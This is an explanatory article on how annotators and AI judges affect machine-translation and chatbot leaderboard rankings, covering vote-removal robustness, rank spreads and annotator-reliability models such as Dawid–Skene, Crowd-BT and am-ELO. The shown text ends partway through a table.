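WMT adopted TrueSkill in 2014, but by then the organisers no longer claimed to rank systems in a strict order. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, called a total ranking "somewhat bogus", because many systems used similar technology and the comparisons contained cycles. They recomputed the ranking on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks, and put systems whose remaining ranges overlapped into the same cluster. In the Finnish–English contest, seven of the 14 systems were in the second cluster. The organisers also began merging identical translations before showing them to annotators, so that nobody could rank two copies differently.

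LMArena now does something similar by showing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps its own. In one example, four models could each have been first. The site previously showed only the best possible rank, which favoured new models because their scores were the most uncertain.

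Clusters and rank spreads account for uncertainty from having too few votes, but not for error from fitting the wrong model. If 300,000 people ranked three systems A, B, C and 200,000 ranked them B, C, A, the intervals would be tiny and B would be alone in first place, although most people ranked A first. The intervals may also be too narrow if they treat every vote as independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data don't identify voters and that one person may have voted several times. The published data therefore don't show whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people or from a few dozen enthusiasts with similar tastes.

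## How far can a few unusual annotators move a ranking?

If n annotators score systems on a 0–100 scale, one annotator who changes a system's score from 0 to 100 raises its mean by 100/n points. If the same annotator also lowers a rival's score from 100 to 0, the gap between the two means moves by 200/n points, which is 40 points with five annotators, 2 with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000.

Few annotators come near these limits, but leads are often small. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the top two translation systems were 0.6 points apart. If an annotator who had rated two such systems equally instead gave the leader 0 and the other 100, that change would reverse a 0.6-point lead in any panel of up to 166 people.

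One unusual annotator can outweigh many ordinary ones. In the earlier example of five annotators, the first four prefer Y to X by 2.25 points on average, and the fifth prefers X by 85. It would take 38 annotators like the first four to put Y back ahead of X.

These limits apply when every annotator supplies the same number of ratings. An annotator who supplies a tenth of all the ratings can move a gap by up to 20 points, however many other people take part.

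Rules that use only orders limit each annotator's effect in a different way. An annotator who changes sides moves a majority margin by two votes, however strongly they feel. With m systems, one annotator can move the difference between two Borda scores by at most 2(m − 1) points. Two votes can still reverse a close result. In the example, Y beats Z by three to two, so any one of the three annotators who prefer Y could reverse that result by changing sides.

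### Why the median can still flip

Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to extreme values by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the result as far as they liked. If scores had no upper limit, replacing one of n scores could move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. The median's is about one half. With five annotators, someone would have to replace three scores to move the median that far, because if three original scores remain, the median lies between the lowest and highest of them.

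But the fifth annotator does reverse the order of X and Y under the median. The other four annotators give X scores of 50, 55, 60 and 70, so X's median must lie between 55 and 60 whatever the fifth score is. They give Y 53, 58, 62 and 71, so Y's median must lie between 58 and 62. These ranges overlap, and the fifth annotator pushes X's median up to 60 and Y's down to 58. Z's median must lie between 52 and 55, so the fifth annotator cannot put Z above Y. A high breakdown point stops one person from moving a median very far, but a small change in the medians can be enough to reverse two close systems.

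The evaluator could instead take the median of each annotator's difference between X and Y. The differences are −2, −3, −1, −3 and 85, so the median is −2 and Y stays ahead. Two more annotators would have to prefer X to reverse this. With an odd number of annotators and no ties, the median always favours the same system as the majority vote, so using the median can also produce cycles.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

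A simple way to check whether a ranking depends on one annotator is to recompute it without each annotator in turn. *MARO* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, includes a check of this kind. Six reviewers graded the correctness of answers from two systems, C and F.

| Reviewer | Subject | C's average grade minus F's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry | +0.143 |
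| 2 | Region | +0.179 |
| 3 | Environment | +0.179 |
| 4 | Population | −0.429 |
| 5 | Culture | −0.214 |
| 6 | All subjects | +0.140 |

Four of the six reviewers favour C, but reviewer 4 favours F so strongly that the average difference between C and F is almost exactly zero when each reviewer counts equally. Removing reviewer 4 gives C a lead of 0.085, while removing any one of the four who favour C puts F ahead.

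Reviewer 4 may look like an outlier only because of the subject they graded. Reviewers 1 to 5 each graded a different subject, so leaving out reviewer 4 also removes many of the grades on population questions, and F may answer those better. *MARO* keeps all six reviewers and doesn't exclude anyone for having a preference or scoring generously.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A public leaderboard has too many votes for a check of every combination. MIT News (2026), in *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, notes that there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from about 57,000. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use an approximation to find votes that matter most. To see whether removing a small share of the votes can change the leader, they proceed as follows:

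1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, each with a weight of 1. Removing a vote means setting its weight to 0.
2. Take the leader and the rival with the closest score.
3. For each vote, calculate how fast the gap between these two scores would change if the vote's weight fell slightly. This rate is the vote's influence.
4. Pick the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to the allowed number, and add up their influences to predict the new gap.
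5. Remove those votes, fit the model again and see whether the order has really changed. If it hasn't, try the next closest rival.

The influence of a vote on the scores follows from the Bradley–Terry likelihood:

rate of change of the scores = A⁻¹x(y − p)

Here x has a 1 for the first system in the vote, a −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The outcome y is 1 if the first system won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted probability that it wins. The matrix A measures how much information all the votes together give about the scores.

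The factor y − p makes surprising votes influential. If the model gives a leader a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, this factor is 0.05 when the leader wins and −0.95 when it loses. One upset therefore pulls the leader down as much as 19 expected wins pull it up.

The refit in step 5 is necessary because the influences are only approximate. Suppose X has beaten Y in 51 of 100 votes, so the gap in strength is log(51/49), or 0.0400. Each of X's wins has an influence of 0.0196, so removing two of them should leave X ahead by 0.0008. In fact, the score is then 49 to 49 and the gap is exactly zero.

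Because of the refit, every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real. But the method can miss reversals, since several votes may matter a great deal together even though none seems important alone. Fewer removals than they found may therefore be enough to change a ranking.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, later ran a similar search on most of the same data. The table shows how many removals each team needed to change the top system. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions for chatbots. The basketball results are there for comparison.

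| Data | Votes or games | Huang and colleagues | Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The teams' counts for WebDev Arena differ by a factor of ten, so these counts depend heavily on the search method, and perhaps on details such as the treatment of ties. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes instead of removing them. Reversing three votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, and reversing 46 changed it on MT-bench. Reversing a vote has about twice the effect of removing it, because it also adds the opposite vote.

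Huang and colleagues removed two votes from a historical sample of Chatbot Arena data covering 64 models, and GPT-4-0125-preview rose from second place to first, past GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview. (The article sometimes swaps the two models' names, but removing a model's losses can only help that model.) The winners of the two votes were Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which the article ranks 43rd and 45th, although an appendix ranks Vicuna-13b 22nd.

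One voter asked how to write installable Python classes and preferred a short answer that broke off in the middle to a detailed one with working examples. The other asked for creative C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred a list of artificial intelligence projects, many not particularly suited to C++, to a list that included a compiler and a memory allocator. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer each time.

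These votes may have been mistakes, but a student could sincerely find a chatbot more exciting than a memory allocator. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters might have clicked on the wrong answer, not paid attention or not known which was better, and that "we can never know what was in the user's mind."

### What removal shows when the leaders are nearly tied

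Removing two votes was enough to change the leader because the two previews of GPT-4 were almost tied. After Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and after they took out the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63. The votes therefore can't settle which preview is better, but someone who picks the wrong one loses very little because the two are nearly equal. The result isn't evidence that removing two votes could bring a mediocre model to the top.

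Evidence for a ranking can be strong even if removing a small share of the votes would reverse it. Suppose X wins 504,000 of a million independent votes against Y. If the systems were equally good, a lead of about 1,000 votes would be typical, so X's lead of 8,000 is almost certainly not due to chance. Yet removing 8,001 of X's wins, only 0.8% of the data, would put Y ahead. The search gets this result by removing only votes that X won, which would not happen by chance.

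Removing votes at random affects the ranking much less. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The same model stayed on top in 77 of the trials. On every other data set they tested, the leader stayed on top in all 100.

Confidence intervals should already show readers which models are nearly tied, and Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking based on them, but removing 29 chosen votes changed which models shared first place in that ranking too. Huang and colleagues argue that the two checks complement each other, because the intervals measure how much scores vary between random samples, while removal tests whether a result depends on a few particular votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a harder test: the lower model had to finish far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times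 as many changes on average.

MT-bench's ranking seems much more robust, since changing its leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 2.7% of the votes, against 0.003% on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because of its expert annotators and carefully written questions. But MT-bench also ranks only six models. In the Chatbot Arena data, every vote that the search removed involved at least one of the two models that changed places. An average model takes part in a third of the votes when there are six models, but only 3% when there are 64, so comparing percentages of all votes exaggerates the difference. Annotator quality also doesn't explain why removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in the basketball data, since nobody had to judge who won.

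The search also counts votes, not people, and one frequent visitor may cast far more than two.

### Replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones

Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied the effect of ordinary carelessness. They used the same sample of Chatbot Arena votes, treated it as a record of true preferences and replaced some of the votes with random ones. The table shows the ranks of the three models they followed.

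| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, one model rose five places and another fell five. These moves probably reflect how closely models are packed in the middle of the list more than any lasting bias. If a system wins a share p of its votes, replacing a tenth of them with coin flips gives it an expected share of 0.9p + 0.05. This moves every system towards 50% without changing their order, as long as they all face the same mix of opponents. The order changes because the gaps are a tenth smaller and the coin flips don't come out exactly even. Llama-2-13b-chat first fell two places and then rose five, which is what we would expect from chance. Zhao and colleagues point out that the three models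 together appeared in less than 10% of the data, and models with fewer votes are easier to move.

Nobody knows what share of real votes are careless, and careless votes are hard to filter out because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged specific qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Discarding votes that disagreed with the majority would have removed much of these students' work.

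Deliberate manipulation can move a model much further than carelessness, because dishonest votes for one model all push in the same direction.

### Changing the whole pool of annotators

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studies what happens to a ranking if the evaluator hires an entirely different group of annotators, rather than what a few unusual annotators do to it. The main data come from MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

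The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so the experts' "majority" answer often depends on how one breaks ties. Jha avoids this problem by looking at the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The two pools gave different answers on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as an answer, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-bench, where the benchmark's authors and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons but agreed on the order of all six models.

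Opposite judgements can cancel out, so differences between two pools of annotators can change the order of two systems only if they produce a net shift towards one system. For example, if the pools name opposite winners in 92 of 1,000 comparisons between X and Y, and each pool favours X in 46 of those 92, both pools give X the same number of wins.

In MultiPref the net shifts were small but not zero. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them and points the right way. Jha puts the standard deviation of this difference at 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve, the chance of a swap across a gap of g points is

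P(swap) = Φ(−g/2.6),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The closest pair in the ranking were 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of a swap.

Jha then estimates what would happen on longer leaderboards. The third column below follows from the formula.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that the order changes at all |
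|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

This calculation assumes that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, however many there are, and that changing the pool shifts each model independently by an amount drawn from the same bell curve. Even spacing is a cautious assumption, because bunching models within the same range makes a swap more likely. The other assumptions are harder to defend. A longer leaderboard might cover a wider range, with larger gaps between models. If experts dislike long answers, the wordy models will all shift together. And part of the 1.9 points must be due to chance, since two groups of crowd workers wouldn't produce identical win rates either.

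Jha trusts the extrapolation because resampling the real comparisons gave the same 28% chance of a change in the six-model ranking as the formula did. But the formula's figure assumed gaps of 4.0 points each, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair alone has a 38% chance of changing places, so the chance of any change must be at least that high. With the real gaps, and treating the pairs as independent, the formula gives about 60%. The match between the two 28% figures is therefore weaker support for the extrapolation than it seems. A change of annotators is still more likely to reorder a longer leaderboard, because neighbours on it are usually closer together.

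Using AI judges instead of people is also a choice of annotator pool. Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 of the comparisons in both orders, and looked at the cases where a judge gave the same answer each time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Reversed its choice when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
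| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. When Jha included the inconsistent cases, the differences shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero. Details of the procedure mattered more. When Jha changed only a judge's answer format, its judgements matched its earlier ones on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons. It switched from the first answer to the second in 146 cases, and from the second to the first in only three. If an evaluator always put the same system first, a bias like this could move that system in the ranking more than a change from crowd workers to experts would.

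### Deciding who rates what

An evaluator can limit the effect of unusual annotators before collecting any ratings by assigning each annotator to rate both systems in a comparison. The WMT contests showed that a harsh annotator distorts a comparison when they rate more of one system's outputs than the other's.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much such choices matter in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each document, which let the researchers simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings and check how often two studies with the same design agreed.

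Their measure, stable ranking probability, is strict. It is the share of pairs of studies in which the second study agrees with every significant difference found by the first. If the first finds that A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D, the second must also put A above B and C above D, though its own differences needn't be significant.

Having the same person rate all the systems' translations of a document helped most. In English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each annotator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. This cancels an annotator's general harshness, but not a dislike of how one system handles a particular kind of text.

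Giving annotators equal shares of the work made rankings more stable in English–German, but in English–Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few annotators did most of the rating. The English–Chinese annotators disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about the systems overall, so it mattered less who did the rating, and each person's ranking became steadier with more documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training. Another reason for equal shares is that a study in which one person rates everything may repeat very well if the same person does it again, but it will reflect only that person's taste. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

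They recommend z-scores only weakly. Z-scores helped most when the design was poor, for instance when annotators rated different mixes of systems, and usually added little when the rest of the design followed their advice.

Song and colleagues later used this design to compare three ways of judging translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways, and the system rankings stayed stable. This suggests that the way of judging had little effect on the ranking when the annotators stayed the same. Song and colleagues didn't try other ways of assigning translations to annotators, so the study can't show whether the assignment affects the ranking.

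Riley and colleagues also advise spending a fixed budget on more documents, with one rating each, rather than on two ratings of half as many. A simple model explains why. Suppose annotators give K ratings to each of N items. Let I be the variance of the true difference between two systems from item to item, and E the variance of the random error in one rating of that difference. The variance of the average difference is then

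I/N + E/(NK).

With a budget of 100 ratings, the error term is E/100 whether we rate 100 items once or 50 items twice. But the item term is I/100 with 100 items and I/50 with 50, so more items are better.

This formula leaves out lasting differences in taste. If M annotators share the work equally, and their lasting preferences between the two systems have variance T, we must add T/M to it. Only adding annotators reduces this term, not adding items, so an evaluator worried about idiosyncratic annotators should collect one rating per item and divide the items among many people. Riley and colleagues had only six or seven translators per language pair and at most three ratings of each output. They warn that their advice may not suit non-experts or other tasks.

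The later *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. It compares models judged on how well they match people's responses, not systems whose outputs people score. A measure that rewards a model for predicting how opinion on an item is split needs many responses, because a single response can't show a split.

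That work also treated each item's raters as a new group. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of people who rated several items. In one data set, the same people rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. When the analysis accounted for this, telling two models apart by accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. One rating per item was still the most efficient choice for accuracy, which depends only on the most common label, but measures that compare the whole spread of opinion needed 4 to 40 ratings per item.

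## Can unreliable annotators be found and given less weight?

Dividing the work among annotators limits how much any one of them can change a ranking, but judgements from careless or confused annotators remain in the data. Evaluators can exclude annotators who fail some test, or keep everyone and use a statistical model to weight each person's votes.

### What each filter catches

There are three common filters. Check questions have known answers, like the damaged translations at WMT. Repeated items show whether annotators agree with themselves. Agreement filters compare each person's answers with everyone else's. They catch different people:

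| Annotator | Check questions | Repeated items | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught |
| Always picks the answer on the left | Caught | Caught only if the answers swap sides | Usually caught |
| Reads the scale upside down | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Has a rare but sincere taste | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Secretly favours one system | Usually missed | Missed | Sometimes caught |

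Check questions work best, but short tests misclassify some annotators. If annotators must get at least four of five two-way questions right, someone clicking at random passes 19% of the time, and a careful person who is right 90% of the time fails 8% of the time. The questions also need answers that nobody could reasonably dispute, which are hard to find when the task is to say which story is better.

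Repeating an item to see whether an annotator gives the same answer requires no answer key, but honest annotators also contradict themselves when they find two outputs equally good. A repeat is therefore informative only if the annotator saw a clear difference.

Agreement filters are the easiest to run and the most dangerous, because a rare taste and a mistake both show up as disagreement. All three filters rate annotators rather than individual answers, so none will catch a single mistake by a careful annotator.

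### The Dawid–Skene model

A model can estimate annotator reliability, a measure of how closely someone's answers follow the common answer, and weight the votes by it, whereas a filter only keeps or removes annotators. The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answer.

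We could count each annotator's errors if we knew the true labels, and knowing how often each annotator errs would let us work out the probable labels. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at either the labels or the error rates, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats.

Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistics program Stan, sets out the model. Each item has a hidden true category, and each category has a prevalence, which is its share of all items. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that they give each label to an item of each true category. For one item,

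P(true category is k, given the labels) ∝ prevalence of k × the product, over annotators, of P(annotator's label, given that the true category is k).

Suppose three annotators label translations as acceptable or faulty, and half of all translations are acceptable. Our current estimate is that annotator A calls 90% of acceptable translations acceptable, and 20% of faulty ones. For B and C the figures are 60% and 40%, so they are little better than chance. A calls one translation faulty while B and C call it acceptable. The two products are

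- acceptable: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018
- faulty: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The chance that the translation is acceptable is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.064) = 0.22, so A outvotes the other two. The same calculation for four translations gives:

| Translation | A | B | C | Chance that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | 0.91 |
| 2 | Faulty | Acceptable | Acceptable | 0.22 |
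| 3 | Acceptable | Faulty | Faulty | 0.67 |
| 4 | Faulty | Faulty | Acceptable | 0.11 |

The second step re-estimates how often each annotator answers "acceptable" for acceptable translations and for faulty ones. The chances add up to 1.91 acceptable translations, which leaves 2.09 faulty ones. A called translations 1 and 3 acceptable, so A's new rate for acceptable translations is (0.91 + 0.67)/1.91 = 0.83. C's rate is (0.91 + 0.22 + 0.11)/1.91 = 0.65 for acceptable translations and (0.09 + 0.78 + 0.89)/2.09 = 0.84 for faulty ones. C now seems more likely to call a translation acceptable when it is faulty, so in the next round C's "acceptable" will count slightly against a translation. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

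Four translations are far too few for this, and the result depends on the starting point. A common choice is to start with the majority label for each item. B agrees with the majority on all four translations and A on only two, so B initially looks perfect and A no better than chance. The starting point matters less with more data, but a model can still rate a lone expert as unreliable if the other annotators share the same error.

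The model assumes that annotators err independently once we know the true category. If three of the annotators are copies of one AI judge, they will agree even when they are wrong, so all three will look reliable. Stan's documentation recommends a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that favours annotators who do better than chance. With two categories, the suggested setting means expecting each annotator to be right about five times in six.

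Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, applied the model to AI judges. If a system's true win rate is p, and a judge recognizes its wins with probability q₀ and its losses with probability q₁, the judge will report a win rate of

pq₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁).

If both probabilities are 0.8, a reported win rate of 62% means a true win rate of 70%. The correction only works if there is a true win rate. Gao and colleagues define it by the preferences of an "average human expert" and explicitly assume that such an expert exists.

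### Crowd-BT: annotators who report the opposite

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. Let d = s(X) − s(Y) be the difference in strength. Annotator k reports the true preference with probability ηₖ and the opposite otherwise, so

P(k prefers X to Y) = ηₖσ(d) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−d).

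When ηₖ is 1, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When it is 0.5, the probability is one half for any pair of systems, so the annotator's votes have no effect. When it is 0, each vote counts as a vote for the other system. Chen and colleagues describe such annotators as malicious or poorly informed. They regard the reversal as an advantage because it recovers information from people who do the task backwards.

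They tested this by simulating 100 annotators who compared 400 pairs drawn from 100 objects, with ten judgements per pair. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method put in the right order. One version of Crowd-BT started by assuming that every annotator was perfect, and the other started from each annotator's score on five check questions.

| Average ηₖ | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all assumed perfect | Crowd-BT, five check questions |
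|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When most annotators were bad, Crowd-BT without check questions produced a ranking that was almost exactly backwards. It had found the two camps but picked the wrong one. Five check questions per annotator were enough to put this right. (The good result at 0.50 probably involved some luck, since the plain model was only just on the right side of one half.)

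The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues had 624 annotators judge which of two passages was harder to read, using 491 documents whose reading level from 1 to 12 was already known. Each annotator could give at most 40 judgements, and together they gave 12,728. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before ranking did worst, at 67.0%. The model estimated that about half of the annotators were perfect, so there was little unreliability to correct.

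### Models with a sensitivity for each annotator

*am-ELO* and a more recent model for AI judges describe reliability differently. They multiply the difference in strength by a sensitivity θₖ:

P(k prefers X to Y) = σ(θₖd).

An annotator with high sensitivity nearly always picks the stronger system, even when the two systems are close in quality, while one with zero sensitivity picks at random.

The two formulas describe different kinds of error. On a close pair, with d = 0.5, an annotator with ηₖ = 0.8 picks the stronger system 57% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks it 56% of the time. On a very unequal pair, with d = 6, the figures are 80% and 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button, while a sensitivity parameter suits those who can't see small differences but notice large ones.

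In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) let an annotator's sensitivity go below zero, which means the annotator tends to prefer the weaker system. They treat such annotators as anomalous and propose warning or excluding them. They also suggest rewarding annotators in proportion to their sensitivity, but that would give people a reason to vote for whatever they expect others to like.

Liu and colleagues tested their model on early votes from Chatbot Arena. To have enough votes to estimate each person's sensitivity, they kept only annotators with at least 50, which left 42 annotators and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. On a common measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.758 and the plain model scored 0.750. A public site where most visitors vote a few times can't gain much from this kind of method.

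The improvement was much larger when Liu and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to half of the annotators, for instance by reversing all their votes. The rankings then changed only about 30% as much as the plain model's, and nearly all the corrupted annotators had sensitivities below zero. The model can therefore find annotators who answer backwards, but this test doesn't show what a negative sensitivity means for a real voter whose votes weren't altered.

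Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for language-model judges in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, but require every sensitivity to be positive. Their reason is that AI judges rarely try to mislead and mostly differ in how well they detect fine distinctions. Under this requirement, a judge that consistently prefers the opposite order gets a sensitivity near zero, so its votes have almost no effect.

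On Chatbot Arena comparisons judged by ten language models, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction. But GPT-4's weighted score was 0.728 and the next model's was 0.725, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide, so the order of the top two is very weak evidence of which is better.

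Another test used six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Their estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. With d = 1, a judge at the bottom of this range picks the stronger system 51% of the time, and one at the top picks it 97% of the time. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference was the weighted model's own ranking from the full data, so the test favours that model.

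Xu and colleagues also report that weighting made the confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena about 5% narrower. But the scores shrank by more than that. They run from −0.58 to 0.73 with weighting and from −0.82 to 1.11 without, so the weighted intervals are wider relative to the spread of the scores. Their simulations are better evidence for weighting. When the simulated judges differed in sensitivity, the plain model's intervals missed the true scores more often as data accumulated, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

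That argument applies only if the judges' differences are in sensitivity. Xu and colleagues say that a sensitivity measures agreement with the ranking the model has learned, not correctness, and that the model doesn't account for biases that judges share. If most of the judges like long answers, the common ranking will favour long answers, and a judge who isn't swayed by length will look unreliable.

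### STABLEVAL and the search for stable rankings

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the Dawid–Skene model but don't pick a single label for each item. Each item instead earns its expected credit:

credit = Σ P(category k) × value of k,

where, for example, an incorrect answer is worth 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1. Translation 2 in the earlier table would earn 1 under majority vote and 0 if we took the more likely label, but its expected credit is 0.22. A system's score is the average credit of its outputs.

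The aim is a ranking that doesn't change when some annotators drop out. To measure this, Bonagiri and colleagues use Kendall's τ to compare the ranking from all annotators with rankings from random subsets of them. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Stability is the average τ over the subsets.

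For four sets of human judgements, they report a related figure, the standard deviation of a system's rank when annotators are removed, averaged over systems. A lower value means the ranking is more stable.

| Data | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, answers to questions | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
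| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit does best only on MT-Bench, and all three methods rank the six models there in the same order anyway. ConvAbuse and QAGS have two systems each, with scores far apart, so almost any method would be stable. Expected credit is the least stable method on MSLR, though with 39 summaries and two annotators there is little data to learn from.

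The simulations don't show an advantage for expected credit over Dawid–Skene either. With five labels per item, both methods had a stability of 0.991, against 0.988 for majority vote. Dawid–Skene had the smallest errors in its scores throughout. With three labels per item, expected credit had larger errors than majority vote, which contradicts the claim in the article's text that it consistently beats majority vote on this measure.

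Stability is also a questionable goal, because a rule can achieve it by ignoring annotators. A rule that ranks systems alphabetically has a stability of 1, and less obvious rules can gain stability in the same way. Suppose 60% of a large group prefer X to Y and we draw five people at random. A majority of the five prefers X 68% of the time, so the average τ is 0.683 − 0.317, or about 0.37. A rule that disregards anyone who prefers Y ranks X first whenever the sample includes at least one person who prefers X, which happens 99% of the time. This rule is far more stable only because it ignores 40% of the group.

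Bonagiri and colleagues prove that, with enough items, their method's ranking stops depending on which annotators remain. The proof assumes the model is correct, including that every item has one true quality level. They warn that a model like theirs could hide genuine minority views if evaluators misapply it. A stability figure is therefore useful only alongside some measure of whether the ranking is right.

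### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare chatbots that differ mainly in the length of their answers. Sixty consistently prefer short answers and 40 consistently prefer long ones. None of them is careless or has misunderstood the task.

A model with one true order can't represent this, so it has to take one group's order as the truth and attribute the other group's disagreement to unreliability. If it takes the order of the 60, the judge-aware model gives the 40 a sensitivity near zero. Crowd-BT gives the 40 an ηₖ near zero and *am-ELO* gives them a negative sensitivity, so both models count a vote by one of the 40 as a vote for the system it was cast against.

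On length, this only exaggerates a lead that the 60 already had. But it affects other questions too. Suppose X and Y write answers of the same length, but only Y cites its sources. All of the 40 prefer Y, and so do 28 of the 60. Suppose also that X and Y do equally well against every other system, and that the model has already learned from those comparisons how to treat the 40.

| Treatment of the 40 | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Winner |
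|---|---|---|---|
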